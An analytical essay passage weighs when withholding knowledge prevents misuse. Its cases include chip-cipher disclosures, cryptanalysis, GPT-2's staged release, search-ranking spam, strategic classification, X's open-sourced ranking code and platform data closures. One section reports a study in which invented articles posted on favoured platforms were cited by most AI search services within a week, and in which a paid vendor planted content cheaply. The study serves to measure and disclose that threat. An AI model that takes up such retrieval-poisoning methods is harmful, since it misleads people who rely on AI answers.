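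Defenders have meanwhile become slower to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network in incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, a first in the 19 years of Verizon's annual survey. The average time to patch grew by almost two weeks. Verizon's researchers blamed patching backlogs more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expected new AI models to worsen the problem. Disclosure was attractive in software because flaws could be fixed quickly and easily, and defenders can now rely on that less.

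### A transit card and a car key

Two court cases involved flaws that had to be fixed in hardware. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen told the Dutch government and the chip maker NXP that they had broken the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transit and building passes around the world. They planned to publish that October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, and in July the court refused. It held that any damage would come from NXP's sale of a faulty chip, and that the researchers' freedom of expression outweighed the company's interest. The paper appeared on schedule, seven months after the warning.

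Two other researchers had already described part of the chip's secret cipher at a hackers' congress in Berlin in December 2007, so an injunction would have withheld the full method from thieves who knew roughly where to look. Organizations that used the card had also been warned. The Dutch government told parliament in March 2008 that passes to public buildings were unsafe, and it could post extra guards while it replaced them. Fare fraud remained possible for years. In 2011 the Dutch journalist Brenno de Winter showed that he could travel on cards altered with software from the internet. Transport companies had chosen to keep the chip in service because replacing millions of cards and readers would have been expensive, and longer secrecy would have made it easier for them to delay replacing it.

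In June 2013, by contrast, the English High Court blocked publication of a paper on Megamos Crypto, which stops a car from starting unless its chip recognises the key. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud had broken the system and told the chip's maker nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen, which used the chip in several of its brands, obtained the injunction. The judge accepted the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

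The researchers had extracted the cipher from a locksmiths' programming tool that had been on sale online since 2009. A well-equipped thief could have done the same four years before the ruling. Working out the attack took skill, so the injunction may have stopped some less able criminals. Owners learned from news reports in 2013 that something was wrong with their cars, but they had to wait two years for the analysis and could do little except buy a steering lock. No public figures show whether the delay prevented thefts. Police recorded many thefts of cars without their keys during those years, but the totals do not separate this attack from the several other electronic methods available to thieves.

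In both cases, the companies that asked for secrecy had sold the faulty product. They knew about the fault for months, while the people relying on the product knew little. The companies' fear of theft may still have been sincere, but having sold the product gave them a second reason to want secrecy, which the public didn't share.

### Cryptography

In 1974, an IBM team designing what became the US encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, already knew about the method, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it in 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had already known about the method and kept it secret.

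Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for sixteen years, even though discovering it took no special equipment. IBM had used its knowledge of the method to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, so American users were protected from an attack they had never heard of. Designers who didn't know about the attack had no reason to guard against it. FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese company published in 1987, was badly vulnerable to it.

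By the late 1970s academics were making their own discoveries in cryptography, and the NSA's director appealed for restraint. In February 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors could send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on one of his patent applications, then withdrawn it after protests.

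The scheme resembled Breit's committee of 1940, but its members were not united by a war or by a belief that the danger was real. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the following decade, and there is little sign that voluntary review slowed it or kept anything important from foreign governments. By 1989, requests to withhold research had become easy to defeat. That year Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

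In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They recommended moving to the government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that rest on different mathematics and are built to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

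Anthropic had behaved differently in July, when an earlier model found new attacks on two other algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both in detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked only against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, so neither affected a system in use. The company seems to have followed the sensible rule of publishing when nobody depends on the broken algorithm and waiting when many people do.

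It is uncertain how much time the silence gives defenders. Two laboratories found the weaknesses independently, and they note in their statement that other countries have laboratories too. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests a head start of months or a few years. The companies expect to need several months to move their own systems, and hospitals, banks and governments will probably take much longer.

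Withholding the names of the algorithms also hurts defenders. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the flaws affect elliptic curves, the mathematics Bitcoin uses to prove that a coin's owner has authorised a payment. An organisation with a hundred systems to replace cannot tell which to replace first. Official messages did not help. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

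Outsiders also have to take the findings largely on trust. This is partly avoidable, because some attacks are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the July attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone given the code could confirm that it recovered keys. Subtler attacks may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. If the new weaknesses allow a full break, the companies could prove it without revealing the method by forging a signature that only the holder of a secret key should be able to make, but this would reveal which algorithm they had broken.

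### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest of these cases to modern AI, and it lasted less than nine months. The company described the model in February and released only the smallest of four versions. It released the next in May, a larger one on 20 August and the full model on 5 November.

The delay for outsiders was shorter still. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, said he had built his own copy, but he decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI. The two students at Brown University, who had used about $50,000 worth of computing, released theirs on 22 August, six months after the announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI's full release. Leahy's restraint achieved nothing once they published, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

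In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the staged release gave people time to prepare, or because few people wanted a machine that wrote passable but unreliable text. The second explanation seems more likely, because the versions already available were nearly as good. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an available version to write and submit 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on health care, then told the officials and withdrew them.

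OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had few drawbacks and probably prevented little harm. It mainly gave OpenAI practice at releasing a model gradually. The company used the time to test how well software could detect the model's text and to set up research partnerships, and it learned that it could expect a lead of about six months.

### What the successes have in common

Three features seem to matter most: how few people have the knowledge, how much an outsider must still spend to use it, and whether a fix is on the way.

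| Case | Who held the knowledge | What outsiders still needed | Fix | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Rival laboratories, one unwilling | Heavy industry | None | Silence collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Laboratories that all agreed | Heavy industry | None | Details secret for about five years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | Rare talent | Better ciphers | Secret for 16 years |
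| Software flaws | The finder, and often attackers | Some programming | A patch | Short secrecy helps, long secrecy rarely |
| Megamos, 2013 | Researchers and users of a tool on sale | Skill and a cheap tool | New hardware | Two-year delay, benefit unknown |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | About $50,000 of computing | Partial detection | Copied in six months, little misuse |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Two laboratories and officials | Unknown | New standards | Too early to judge |

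Withholding lasted longest where a few like-minded people held the knowledge. An expensive next step helped even more, but that makes the secrecy itself hard to credit. Germany could have read every American paper on graphite and still lacked the coke to make it. When the next step is very expensive, withholding lasts longer but matters less, because the expense is already stopping people. Withholding probably helps most when the next step is moderately expensive, in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

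When a problem can be fixed, secrecy about it can end once the fix is ready. Software makers ask for weeks of secrecy and can say how they will use the time, and the laboratories that found the cryptographic weaknesses can point to the new standards. The court cases had no comparable plan, so the judges had to weigh danger against secrecy with no set end to either.

None of these features justifies keeping the general method of ranking secret, since every serious platform already uses it. Only one company holds a given set of weights, but it can change a harmful weight in an afternoon, which is faster than any software patch because users don't have to install anything. The software evidence suggests that a threat of disclosure would make the company act sooner.

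Persuasion methods look more like the GPT-2 case. A moderately funded group could probably attempt the next step. Secrecy would also have no natural end date, because there is no fix to wait for.

Reinforcement learning for large models is most like the fission work of 1940 in the resources it requires, since using a new recipe at full scale takes a great deal of computing power. But Breit's physicists wanted the same side to win a war, whereas the AI laboratories that hold this knowledge compete for customers and staff, and several may be working on the same recipe at once. People at any of these laboratories would recognize Joliot's reasons for refusing Szilard, which were that rivals would publish first and take the credit and the funding.

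## Does keeping ranking methods secret stop their misuse?

Outsiders can misuse a ranking system by changing a page or post so that it ranks higher than it deserves, and the company that runs the system can misuse it by pursuing an objective that harms users. Secrecy may hinder outsiders, because they have to guess the rules. It cannot stop the company that wrote the rules, although it may keep other companies from copying them.

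### Web search since PageRank

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, published PageRank, a formula that scores web pages by their links. A link counts as a vote for the page it points to, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. The score of page A is

PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (PR(T1) ÷ C(T1) + PR(T2) ÷ C(T2) + ...)

where T1, T2 and so on are the pages that link to A, and C is the number of links on each of them. An average page scores about 1.

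Brin and Page expected the method to resist manipulation, because links from important sites would cost money. But a page with no incoming links still scores 0.15, and a spammer can make such pages for almost nothing. Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 of them, all linking only to the same target page, and the target links back to them all. The target then scores 460. Networks of this kind, called link farms, became a standard way to cheat, and anyone who had read the paper could work out why they were effective.

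Search spam is older than PageRank. Brin and Page complained in 1998 that advertisers were already misleading search engines, and that the companies that ran them published so little that search was "largely a black art". Spammers had beaten those secret rules by repeating popular words on a page, often in text the same colour as the background. Anyone who noticed that links helped could have invented the link farm without seeing the PageRank formula. Publishing the formula probably saved spammers some time, but nobody has measured how much.

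Google's toolbar may have been more useful than the published PageRank formula to people manipulating search rankings. From 2000, the browser add-on displayed a rounded PageRank score for any page a user visited, and link sellers used the scores to set prices. Buyers could learn from the formula only that links mattered, but the toolbar let them see which ones were worth paying for. Google stopped showing the scores in 2016.

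By 2011 Google ranked pages with hundreds of signals and kept their weights secret, yet spam continued. That February *The New York Times* reported that thousands of paid links had kept the retailer J. C. Penney at the top of searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues followed 7,392 product-review searches on three search engines for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized for search and to carry more affiliate links, which pay a page's owner for sales. Changes to the ranking reduced the spam only temporarily. Secrecy may still have made spam more expensive, but there is no comparable search engine with public weights to test this against.

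A 2024 leak of internal Google Search documentation came closest to testing whether secrecy prevents misuse. In March an automated tool posted the documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, apparently by mistake. Two marketing consultants, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, publicised it in late May. The documents listed more than 14,000 attributes that Google could record about pages, sites and searches, but did not include weights or show which attributes affected the ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned that they might be outdated or incomplete.

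No public study has shown that spam increased after the leak, as it should have if secrecy about the signals had been holding it back. The effect would be hard to isolate anyway, because Google had introduced stricter spam policies that March and language models were making spam much cheaper to write. The leak was more clearly useful for holding Google to account. It listed measures of users' clicks and of a whole site's authority, and Google's representatives had spent years denying or playing down the effect of such things on ranking.

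### Guessing a hidden rule

The usual case for secrecy assumes that people who don't know a rule cannot adapt to it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assumed instead that people would guess the rule. They cited volunteers in Germany who had pooled their personal data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

Their model concerns a classifier, a rule that sorts people into two groups, such as approved and rejected. For example, a hypothetical bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. Applicants can inflate their scores, for instance by opening extra credit cards, but inflating them by more than 50 points is more trouble than the loan is worth.

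1. The bank expects this and sets the bar at 650. If it publishes the bar, everyone between 600 and 649 climbs to 650 and gets a loan. Nobody below 600 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.
2. The bank now hides the bar. Applicants look at which of their friends got loans and conclude that it is 640.
3. Those between 590 and 639 climb to 640 and stop. Those between 640 and 649 believe they have already qualified and do nothing. The bank rejects them all, including every qualified applicant below 650.

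The applicants' guess was off by only ten points, but the bank now makes mistakes across a fifty-point range. Ghalme and colleagues call the applicants in this wider range the enlargement set. A guess that is too high does less damage. If applicants believe the bar is 660, only those between 600 and 609 lose their loans, because they think the bar is out of reach, though some others go to unnecessary trouble.

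The "price of opacity" is the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with a published one. Let e be the share of people a bank gets wrong when it publishes its rule, and E the share whose result changes when it hides the rule. Hiding the rule can correct mistakes for at most a share e of people, and every other change is a new mistake, so the price of opacity is at least E − 2e. Secrecy therefore makes the bank less accurate whenever it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule got wrong.

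Ghalme and colleagues then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lender. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples to learn from, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed a published rule failed the hidden one. People with few contacts on the lender's social network would have the fewest examples.

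These results depend heavily on what the bank expects. It raised its bar because it assumed everyone would know the bar, then hid it. A bank that could predict people's guesses about the bar would choose a better rule, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that it could learn one. They also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy. The model therefore shows that secrecy can backfire, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

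How long secrecy lasts also matters. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), simulated applicants pooled what they saw of a fixed secret rule, and the benefit of hiding it disappeared within 100 observations. A spam operation can collect that many in an afternoon by posting to a feed and watching what happens, while a local newspaper may never try, so secrecy about weights could hold back the honest publisher for longer than the spammer. Changing the rule often may not help the company. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes when people respond to a blend of past rules, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025).

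A company can also publish part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a firm that announces a range of possible rules and privately picks one. For example, an employer might say that an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both. An intermediate amount of uncertainty generally gave the best results. A platform could likewise announce that a reply counts for between 5 and 15 likes, and auditors would then know roughly what the feed rewards. But Hikri and Rosenfeld assumed that people plan for the worst case, and a spammer who loses almost nothing by posting doesn't need to.

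### When disclosure helps people cheat

Some disclosures help people cheat. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) tried to identify which ones by asking how closely the signals in a rule match what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter those signals, and whether altering them leads to wrong decisions. For example, a borrower who starts paying bills on time after learning that this raises credit scores has become a better borrower. They concluded that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown.

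Social media feeds are more vulnerable to manipulation than many of the systems companies worry about. A reply is weak evidence that a post is good, since people also reply to taunts. Someone with a hundred accounts can fake replies, and if this works, other users see a worse feed. A platform therefore has a better reason to hide how much weight it gives replies than a bank has to hide that it favors people who pay on time. The reason is much weaker for signals that are hard to fake.

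Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested disclosure on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the formula, while others knew only what the app was meant to detect.

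When participants could see an ordinary formula, its average error rose from $4.00 to $4.93, or 23%. The researchers also built a formula that relied less on behaviour people could easily change, such as sending texts. When they disclosed that one, its error was $4.31, 8% higher than that of the ordinary formula kept secret. The new design thus avoided about two-thirds of the increase in error caused by disclosure. Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Those trying to look rich tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, when the formula rewarded the opposite, though these estimates were too noisy to be sure of.

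This experiment is probably the best direct evidence for secrecy, since the researchers assigned disclosure at random and measured what people did. However, the challenges were short and gave participants little chance to learn a hidden formula, so secrecy would probably protect less over several years. The formulas also predicted some traits poorly, explaining only about 2% of the variation in income. Still, the experiment suggests that a platform worried about gaming could give less weight to signals that are easy to fake instead of keeping its formula secret.

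### A market in AI search citations

AI search services look up web pages, write an answer and cite some of the pages as sources. The companies that run them reveal little about how the services choose sources. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could influence the choice anyway. They put 120 questions to ten services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Doubao, and collected 17,211 citations. Each service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and found low or medium barriers to doing so on 15.

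Next they invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and published articles about it on nine platforms that the services favoured. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within a week. When the team repeated this with ten more invented topics, nine reached at least one service. In five matched comparisons, an article on a favoured platform always appeared in answers first. The best of the less favoured platforms needed 20 articles to appear at all, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog earned no citations within a week. Some services kept citing articles for days after the team deleted them.

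An invented topic has no competing pages, so these results overstate what someone could do with a subject that many pages already cover. On an opinion question that was already widely discussed, only three services cited the planted articles. Liu and colleagues did not test whether readers believed the answers.

Firms already sell this kind of influence under the name generative engine optimization. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised entry prices ranging from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. One vendor agreed to promote a fictitious imaging technique for $14. It placed 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, using accounts with long histories of posts about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. A single purchase cannot show how often vendors succeed, but it shows that secrecy about citation methods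 had not prevented the trade. A vendor that can see which sites an AI service favours doesn't need to know why it favours them.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services, six of which acknowledged them. They published their measurements, including which platforms each service preferred and how results changed with the number of articles, but withheld their templates and tools for producing the articles. They argued that manipulators could already buy this knowledge, while defenders needed the figures to judge the threat.

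That argument is convincing for the vendors but less so for an amateur, who now has a free guide to where to post. Withholding the templates may also protect less than it seems to, because the paper describes the articles' format, down to the minimum number of subheadings and the use of statistics and quotations. A language model could probably write a usable template from that description.

### Methods that the deployers published

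Keeping the general method secret does little to prevent harm by the platforms themselves, and some of the largest platforms have published their methods. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, released in late 2018, describes how Google researchers trained YouTube's recommendations by reinforcement learning. The system treats each recommendation as an action and learns from what users watch afterward. Its training data come from earlier recommendations, so they contain few examples of videos that the old system seldom showed. The researchers correct for this by reweighting the records. If the old system recommended a video 1% of the time and the new one would do so 3% of the time, that record counts three times as much.

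Minmin Chen, one of the researchers, said in a 2019 talk that the change had raised views across YouTube by nearly 1% and was its most successful launch in two years, according to *The New York Times*. In 2022, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published Monolith, a system that updates a recommendation model within minutes of users' latest actions. ByteDance released code for Monolith and reported using it in a product it sells to other businesses.

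Withholding these papers could only have stopped other companies from copying the methods. It would not have protected anybody on YouTube or TikTok. Companies do copy each other. The ranking model in Twitter's 2023 code used MaskNet, which researchers at the Chinese platform Sina Weibo had published two years earlier. But Twitter was a large company with plenty of data, and there is no public count of smaller firms that adopted YouTube's method or Monolith, so the evidence on whether publication spread them is thin.

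Smaller firms would have had trouble benefiting anyway. YouTube's correction needs records of very many recommendations, and updating a model every few minutes achieves little if few users have done anything since the last update. A small firm might also be unable to tell whether the method worked. Suppose 10% of a service's visitors watch a second video, and a new method raises that to 10.1%. A standard experiment would need about 1.4 million visitors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Lack of users and data therefore probably held smaller firms back more than lack of knowledge did, though this is inferred from what the methods require, not from evidence about particular firms.

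The papers were also of limited use to auditors. They explained how to raise engagement or keep a model up to date, but did not examine whether users were better off as a result. A company can therefore publish the research most useful to its rivals and still withhold the findings its critics want.

### What happened when X published its code

X has released more of its ranking system than any other large platform, but in an irregular way.

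| Release | What X published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code and weights | Trained models, user data, code for most safety models |
| September 2025 | About 615,000 lines of code | Working values for the ranking weights |
| January 2026 | Code for a rewritten system | Ranking weights, trained model |
| May 2026 | A small demonstration model | Ranking weights, full model |
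| August 2026 | Ranking weights, a model outsiders can run, visibility filters | User data, other parts of the codebase |

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish an update every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). On 15 May, sixteen weeks after the January release, the public repository showed only two sets of changes, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis written partly by language models. The model released that day was a 3-gigabyte miniature version.

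The August release made the public code ten to fifteen times larger, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. X also began testing a page where users could check whether X had limited the reach of their posts. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) points out that the page mostly provides aggregate statistics in raw data files, which few users will be able to interpret.

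Even publishing X's complete code would not prove that its servers run it. In July, Musk promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would help auditors more than another 100,000 lines of code, but Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

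The releases did expose X's own ranking choices, including a boost for paying subscribers in the 2023 code. Readers also found labels in that code marking whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to compile statistics, and the company soon deleted the labels from the public code. Outsiders could not tell whether it had also removed them from the live system.

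Some evidence suggests that people used the 2023 code to attack others. The code showed that blocks, mutes and reports lowered an account's reputation score, so a coordinated group could reduce the reach of someone it disliked. A public catalogue of software flaws listed this as CVE-2023-29218, with a note that attackers had exploited it in March and April 2023. Twitter released the code only on 31 March, so any attacks earlier that month cannot have depended on it. Groups had also used mass reporting against their opponents long before the release. The catalogue entry does not record how many attacks took place or whether they became more common after the release.

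People adapted within hours of the August 2026 release. That day, Ryan Malk told other users to stop chasing likes because a copied link counted 40 times as much (*Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*). He also repeated the common but mistaken claim that a single report could destroy a post. Two weeks later, Houghton (2026) advised musicians about video uploads, chains of replies and penalties for links in *X Opens Algorithm*. Some of this advice might improve a post, but some would only help a dull post rank higher.

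Nobody appears to have measured whether gaming rose after 13 August. A researcher could count how often posts asked readers to copy their links before and after that date, and check whether such posts also gained reach. That would require a large sample of posts, and since 2023 X has charged more for its data than most researchers can afford.

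## Whom did restrictions on platform data stop?

Social media platforms once let outsiders collect far more data than they do now. Many of the restrictions date from 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Platforms said they were closing their APIs to protect users. If the closures worked, data misuse should have become rarer or harder, and that benefit has to be weighed against the research they prevented.

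### Cambridge Analytica

The method behind Cambridge Analytica's work was public before the company used it. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of 58,466 volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and answered questionnaires. Using only the likes, a statistical model distinguished Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. Its personality predictions were much less accurate. Their correlations with people's test scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, so even the best explained less than a fifth of the variation between people.

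In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app that gathered similar data for Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's API also let apps collect data about their users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan's app had reached up to 87 million people. Two of the researchers who wrote the 2013 study had worked at the same university, so Kogan could probably have learned the method without reading the paper. He could not have applied it to American voters without their data, which Facebook's API supplied.

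The targeting probably changed few votes. Britain's data protection regulator, which had seized the company's computers, told Parliament in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard. The regulator thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and found that some of the company's staff had doubted them. Company executives had conceded in 2017 that they did not use personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

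Some of the best-known evidence for such targeting comes from advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues reported that matching Facebook advertisements to people's personalities raised purchases by up to 50%. Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Persuading someone to buy face cream is also very different from changing their vote. The clearest harm was that millions of people lost control of their data.

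Facebook had decided to stop apps from collecting data about users' friends well before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It announced the change in April 2014 and applied it to most existing apps a year later. Under the new rule, an app with as many users as Kogan's would have collected 270,000 profiles instead of 87 million. This is a good example of withholding that worked, and it blocked only the type of access that had caused the problem.

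The 2018 closures went much further. Facebook restricted its main API so severely that researchers could no longer collect its data systematically without breaking its terms of service (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Post-API Age*).

### Was privacy a pretext?

Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called these closures the "APIcalypse" in 2019. *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* (Bruns and Vodden, 2026) repeats his argument that Facebook and Twitter used the scandal as an excuse for the closures. The closures also kept out independent researchers while critics were blaming the platforms for doing too little about disinformation and hate speech.

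The platforms replied that open APIs had leaked personal data and that they could not control what happened to a dataset once someone had downloaded it. Facebook also disclosed in April 2018 that people had abused its phone-number search to copy public profiles, and that this could have affected most of its users. Bruns and Vodden consider the concern about downloaded data valid but think the platforms exaggerated it. They say real harm from academics sharing data with one another is extremely rare.

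Kogan is an exception to that defence, because he was an academic. He collected the data through a private company and passed it to a political consultancy. Most researchers don't do this, but a platform could not have told from his university address that he would. One such case can affect more people than a thousand harmless ones. That is a good argument for checking who applies and what they will do with the data, but a weaker one for closing an API to everybody, especially when the worst leak had ended three years earlier.

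Platforms may also have had a commercial motive besides privacy. Mimizuka and colleagues point out that language models need large amounts of text for training, which made users' posts more valuable and platforms more reluctant to give them away. This would explain why some of the strictest limits came in 2023, long after Cambridge Analytica had closed, and why platforms imposed them by charging for data.

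### Twitter's prices and the end of CrowdTangle

Until 2023, Twitter gave approved academics free access to about 10 million posts a month. *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Samuel, 2025) reports that Twitter's free APIs supported more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and ended the free access within months.

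| Access to posts on Twitter/X | Price | Posts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic programme, until 2023 | Free | About 10 million |
| Cheapest paid tier, 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 |
| "Pro" tier, 2023 | $5,000 a month | 1 million |
| Largest customers | $42,000 a month or more | By contract |

A doctoral student who wanted a million posts had to pay $5,000 for a month's access. Anyone who wanted as many posts as the academic programme had provided would have had to negotiate a contract that cost about a junior researcher's annual salary each month. Reddit soon restricted its free API too.

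Musk said the free API was "being abused badly" by scammers and people manipulating opinion, and that a fee of about $100 with an identity check would help. But Twitter kept a free tier that let software publish up to 1,500 posts a month. The new prices therefore fell more heavily on reading posts than on the abuse he described, since someone running a hundred taunting accounts mainly needs to publish.

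In August 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts as they spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, did not fully open to approved applicants until November, so many researchers had little access to Meta's data during the last months of the US presidential campaign.

The library is a "clean room", where researchers can analyse data but cannot export most of it. In the original version, researchers connected through one virtual computer to another and wrote programs there. Bruns and Vodden found this exceptionally slow from outside the United States. A newer version is much easier to use, but it deletes all the data in a researcher's working folder on the first of each month, which makes it hard to track anything over a year. The library is practically unusable for researchers who cannot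 program. Even those who can program cannot combine its posts with data from another platform's clean room, so they can compare Facebook with TikTok only in broad totals.

CrowdTangle also gave limited access. It covered mainly pages and groups with over 25,000 followers. In *Seeing like an API*, Cullen, Ellison and Pasquetto (2026) interviewed 20 academics who had worked around its missing comments and unexplained removals of posts. The new library includes comments and, since November 2025, covers accounts with as few as 100 followers. Meta therefore replaced a quick, easy tool with one that covers more but is harder to use. A newsroom tracing a false story on election night has lost more from the change than a university team with two programmers and a year to work.

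### Researchers who gave up

In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access, surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. They reported 30 cancelled studies of X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had left a platform, 104 in all, according to Silverman (2025) in *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't*. Samuel reports that most cited fear of being sued.

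The survey is good evidence that the restrictions stopped some research, but it is not a reliable measure of how much. The Coalition's members had an interest in the answer, and people whose projects had failed were probably more likely to respond. The figure also leaves out how many studies of X went ahead, so it can't show what share were stopped. A project that moved to another platform may still have produced useful research. The survey also came soon after X had sued a group of researchers, when fear of lawsuits was at its height.

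*Access Denied* (2025), from the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, reports a Danish survey of 222 researchers about all large platforms. It found that 51% had avoided a platform because they could not get its data, and 33% had redesigned a project. Among those who had avoided a platform, 65% had avoided Facebook and 53% X, or about 33% and 27% of all respondents. Fear of breaking a platform's terms of service had led 44% of all respondents to avoid certain methods.

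The fact sheet does not explain how the Center recruited its respondents, so these percentages may not hold for Danish researchers in general. The Center also asked whether people had *ever* avoided a platform, and some may have done so before 2018, when access was easier but far from complete. The number who avoided methods because of the terms of service is perhaps the most interesting, since reading or hearing about a contract deterred these researchers without a platform having to refuse them anything.

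Some researchers did not apply for platform data because they did not know they could. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers about the access programmes that European law now requires. Of those who explained why they had not applied for Google Search data, 22 did not know the programme existed. For X, only two did not know, and 15 objected to the application process, which they called slow, unclear or too expensive. Most of those who had applied to any platform were still waiting or had been refused.

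Funding was a more common problem for researchers than access to data. In the Coalition's 2025 survey of 91 people, nearly nine in ten named funding as their biggest challenge, while about six in ten struggled to get basic data. US government cuts to research grants would have ended some of these projects even if every API had stayed open.

### Who carried on

While academics were losing access, companies could still buy it. Silverman and a colleague counted more than 250 commercial tools for monitoring social media, which cost from about $500 to $8,000 a month. Posing as customers, they interviewed 21 of the firms. Some had agreements with the platforms. Many used software to copy posts from the sites, a practice called scraping, or bought posts from others who did. One sales representative told them that after Facebook tightened its rules, the firm had still "found a way to get more data".

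Silverman co-founded CrowdTangle and campaigns for researchers' access, and the interviews took place where salespeople had reason to boast. Still, the size of the market would be hard to explain if the restrictions had kept commercial users out. Meltwater, one of the largest firms, reported revenue of $439 million in 2022 and more than 27,000 clients.

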